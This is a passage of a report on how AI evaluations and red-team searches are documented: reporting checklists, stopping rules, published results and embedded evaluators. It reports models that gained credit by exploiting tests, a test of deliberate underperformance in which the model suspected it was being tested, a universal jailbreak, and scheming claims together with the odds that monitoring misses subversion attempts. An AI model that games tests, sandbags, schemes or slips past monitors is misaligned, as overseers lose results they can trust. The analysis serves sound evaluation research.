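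The criterion on ruling an ability in or out would also improve reports of null results. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the multiple-choice questions are probably easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill. A red team could likewise state in advance how large a failed search it would require before calling a target robust.

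Each criterion earns one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it does so partially, and nothing otherwise. Several criteria are alternatives, so not all 28 normally apply to a single test. For a test with a model as judge and a human baseline, 3 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 23 criteria apply. If a reader adds up the points, a report on such a test can omit the model version, the safeguards and the elicitation and still earn 20 of 23, or 87%. The individual grades are therefore more informative than the total.

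Under the standard, only information in the model report itself counts, even if a benchmark's original paper contains the missing detail. Developers must therefore repeat some material, but readers don't have to guess whether the developer followed the original procedure.

McCaslin and colleagues designed version 1 of the standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. They expect many of the criteria to be useful for red-teaming too, but say the standard is not sufficient for it. Its criteria cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full credit if the report describes it fully. Even a very detailed report may not make replication possible, because the test may have used a private model version, scaffold or set of questions.

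### Guidance from government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that study AI evaluation. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice to outside evaluators who run existing tests. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards institute, and adds detail on subjects such as capability elicitation.

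The Network's advice on logs is more demanding than STREAM's checklist. The Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment, both for the model under test and for any model that acts as judge. They should store these with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. They should also label each log as debugging, development or final test. An auditor can then see whether a published figure came from the planned final run or from a development run that happened to produce a good result.

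For elicitation, the Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

This division prevents testers from tuning their prompts to the final questions, but it makes the final score less precise. With 100 items, the final set contains at most 30, and a score of 15 out of 30 has a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 67%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. If a benchmark is small, it may be better to tune on other tasks of the same kind and keep most of the benchmark for the final score.

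Under the guidance, evaluators should always apply the same scoring criteria and graders to the models they compare, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know its best performance. Adapting prompts also makes sense in red-teaming, because an attack that works on one target may fail on another. Even with a shared judge, the comparison may be unfair, because the judge's error rates can differ between targets. The Network advises checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, but this would reveal the problem only if the sample included enough responses from every target.

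The guidance does not cover red-teaming itself, but the Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on and to document the methods and effects of any jailbreak they used. It leaves open which recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases its recommendations on the kind of claim a test is meant to support. To estimate what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible scaffold (which OpenAI calls a "harness"), tools and budget. To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and either use the same scaffold for both or choose a standard set of scaffolds in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

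The last of these recommendations rules out both too little effort and too much. Simple prompts may miss an attack that an expert would find, so finding nothing with them supports only a narrow claim. But OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. A report should therefore state whose resources the budget represents. A search that costs $50,000 may be a fair test of safeguards against a criminal organisation but a poor guide to what a teenager could do.

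OpenAI asks evaluators to report the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the elapsed time and cost, and the expected cost per success where it applies. It also asks them to explain how they looked for false successes, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work through that interface. This is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't ensure strong elicitation. METR, for example, found no significant advantage for Codex over METR's own scaffold. An evaluator who has another scaffold should report the results with both.

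Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers a different kind of test, the safety evaluation, which it defines as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. It explains that the company's description of a model as "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, so the comparison depends on how good those evaluations are.

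Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers who study AI's effects on users' wellbeing to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure excessive refusal as well as harm. Red-team reports would also benefit from measuring both, because a target that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

### Gaps in the guidance

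The table compares the three documents that set out detailed reporting or record-keeping items. "No separate item" means a document's list doesn't name the condition, although a broader item may cover it. For instance, a token budget could come under STREAM's question about elicitation.

| Condition | STREAM version 1 | International Network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Exact model version | Version, provider and known serving details | Model, reasoning setting, tools and scaffold |
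| Safeguards | Those active during the test | On or off, with the reason | Configuration tested |
| Budget | No separate item | Number of trials and reasoning effort | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Attacker | Red-teaming not covered | Methods of any jailbreak used | Attack strategy, scaffold and effort |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs and uncertainty | Several trials per item and uncertainty | No separate item |
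| Judge | Type, process and comparison with other graders | Check against human verdicts | Scoring method |
| Logs | No separate item | Full task and judge logs | Evidence of how the result came about |
| Random seed | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Stopping rule | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |

The missing random seed does limited damage, since a recorded seed doesn't guarantee the same output on a hosted model anyway.

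The omission of stopping rules is a more serious gap. A developer could meet every item in the table's first seven rows and still leave readers unable to tell whether testers extended the searches that had failed. Such extensions can make one attack look stronger than another that is equally good. Benchmarks seldom have this problem because they end when the model has answered every item, which may be why guidance written with benchmarks in mind omits stopping rules. Under a standard for adaptive testing, developers would need to report the stopping rule, when testers chose it, and why each search ended.

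STREAM and the Network mention preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods before they collect data. The Network describes it as agreeing on and approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator starts work on the model. Preregistering a red-team search would also mean setting its stopping rule in advance.

### What published reports disclose

Some published reports include a detail that changes how to interpret the headline result. The table gives OpenAI's summaries of four examples from outside evaluators.

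| Evaluator and subject | Headline result | Detail published with it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.4 | Time horizon of about 13 hours | About 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes from exploiting the tests |
| UK AISI, simulated cyberattacks | Up to 59% better performance with 100 million tokens than with 10 million | Performance was still rising at the largest budget |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 safeguards | One jailbreak worked across all the malicious queries supplied | Experts used Codex to build a scaffold that kept and reused the jailbreak |
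| Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 | Almost no sign of deliberate underperformance | Signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples |

Reading the transcripts can change a result substantially. In METR's evaluation, more than half of the apparent time horizon came from successes that reviewers rejected. METR published the figures with and without those successes, so readers who disagree with its decisions can see how much those decisions affect the estimate.

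Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block its release. The model's accuracy was still between 99.6% and 100%. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when the researchers removed the threat. Given its overall accuracy, it must also have answered nearly all of the other 48% correctly. That makes the result somewhat more reassuring, because it suggests that recognising the test was not the only reason the model answered honestly, although a model can suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

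The Google DeepMind study of agent swarms is one of the best documented of the adaptive searches covered in earlier sections. It reports the target versions, the attacking models, the query limit, the scoring rule and the stopping rule, which the guidance omits, so readers can tell exactly what its resistance rates mean. Its main weakness is that it gives only one figure per condition.

OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections is much harder to check, because outsiders can't run that attacker. An independent team could attack the same model with its own program, but a success rate of 1% would not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, since the two attackers would differ. Users also can't tell from the figure how long the model would resist a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making 2,000 attempts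 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the failures were concentrated on a few goals, the model might resist any number of attempts on most goals.

A null result can be just as hard to interpret. The executive summary of Anthropic's card reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 in its discussion of cybersecurity safeguards. The sentence doesn't give the size of the search or define "critical", so anyone who quotes it should add both. The definition matters because the red-team study described earlier confirmed many harmful responses from the same model. The two findings can both be true if none of those responses came from a jailbreak that met Anthropic's definition.

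Anthropic has also compared its automated red-teaming with its bug bounties, in which outsiders earn rewards for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of having a method at least as good as all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11.

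This comparison is useful to publish because it tests the attacker as well as the target. But the original goal measured success by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which could be counted in several ways. Suppose the bounty participants find three jailbreaks that each work on almost any request, and the automated system finds 40 that each work on only one request. Which side did better would depend on whether the comparison used the number of findings or their breadth. Readers would also need to know how much effort each side made, and whether the automated system had learned from the participants' submissions.

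None of the lists in the earlier table has a specific item for the targets an attacker trained on, even though this can bias a comparison, as Shade's training against Claude models may have done.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check private records that a public report can't include. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It hopes that evaluators with deep access will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

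METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how the terms of access can limit a review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but did not change their conclusions.

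Jurkovic and colleagues disclose enough for readers to judge how much weight to give the review. The review can show whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence in the company's report, but not whether the report left out a failed test. The veto is also a problem, even though Anthropic did not use it. If a company can block reviews, the public may see mostly favourable ones, just as a developer who runs three searches can publish only the one that found no problems. METR expects different terms in future.

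The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for terms that would rule out such a veto. Under these terms, evaluators would have full editorial control, and companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter also asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators at each company who are free to say where they disagree.

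The letter cites the standard AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) as an example of how to set out such terms. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on independence have serious gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

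Those objections matter for reproducibility because evaluators make many small decisions that could favour a company, such as when to stop a search or how to treat a doubtful success. A complete log limits the harm from a biased judgement because another person can review the doubtful successes. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's choice of which searches to run, since a log can't show what an omitted search would have found.

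### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators' access to companies can lead to useful results. The objection in its title is strong, because an evaluator can work inside a company with access to every log and still publish a conclusion that nobody can check. To produce evidence, the evaluator has to use that access to answer a specific question and then explain how they did so.

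Apollo Research has a proposal of this kind. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators' task is to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

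1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Stating the claims separately shows what evidence each one needs. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. To support that claim, evaluators need to know how much of the model's activity the logs cover and how often monitoring misses an attempt. Suppose the model made three independent attempts and monitoring catches 80% of the attempts within its coverage. If monitoring covers all of the model's activity, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it covers a random half, it has only a 40% chance of catching each attempt, and the chance of missing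 all three rises to 0.6³, or about 22%. Evaluators could have the same access and find the same clean logs in both cases.

The claim about red-teaming is a null result, so it depends on the attacker, the budget and the stopping rule. An embedded evaluator has an advantage because it may be able to see searches the company left out of its public report.

Apollo Research is piloting part of this approach at OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, evaluation and internal use. The agreement limits their access to a defined scope but lets them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. That right is valuable because readers can't judge a finding of "no subversion" without knowing which records the team could not see.

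The same team has worked with OpenAI on earlier studies. That experience should help it navigate the company's systems, but it is also a reason to have a second evaluator with a different history.

### Legal duties

Legal and political commitments now address some of these issues in general terms. According to the Network, the third appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity. In the United States, Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge concerns who examines a company, so the public's ability to check a particular test still depends on what the examiner may publish.

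### Secrecy, time and the reader

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Anthropic (2026) redacts parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company can read the full version. Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar view of evaluations, which UK AISI summarises as maximum transparency about the purpose and method of a test, combined with "selective disclosure" that withholds dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

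This defence doesn't cover most test conditions, because they give an attacker little help. McCaslin and colleagues show how a report can separate safe details from dangerous ones, using an invented question about modifying a dangerous pathogen. They remove the pathogen's name, the method and the laboratory steps, but keep the question's structure, the approximate length of the removed passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. STREAM also gives credit for sensitive details that the developer withholds from the public, if an independent party has received them and supplies an attestation.

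Some conditions fall between these cases. If a developer reports that a filter blocked 300 attempts and then failed, attackers learn that persistence can work. A detailed description of the active safeguards may also show which ones are missing. The developer could reasonably publish a range for the attempt budget and give the exact figure to an outside evaluator. Comparisons would be less precise, but readers could still tell a search of a few dozen attempts from one of several thousand.

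Lack of time is a better reason for skipping a test than for leaving out the conditions of one already run. Developers often prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from many teams. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria, many needed only a few sentences. The budget and the model version should already be in the run record. Human checks of a judge and repeated searches take substantial extra work, and a small evaluator may not be able to do both. The French evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI also summarises, recommends starting with what is relevant to the decision at hand.

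The extra text for a null result can be very short, as in this invented example: "Twelve experienced testers spent 600 hours, and an automated attacker made 40,000 attempts, against the released model with its filters on. We fixed both limits in advance and ran no other searches. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on more than half of our 50 test requests." These sentences reveal no attack and little about the defences. Without them, a cautious reader has to allow that the search may have lasted only an afternoon, and the developer gets no credit for its work.
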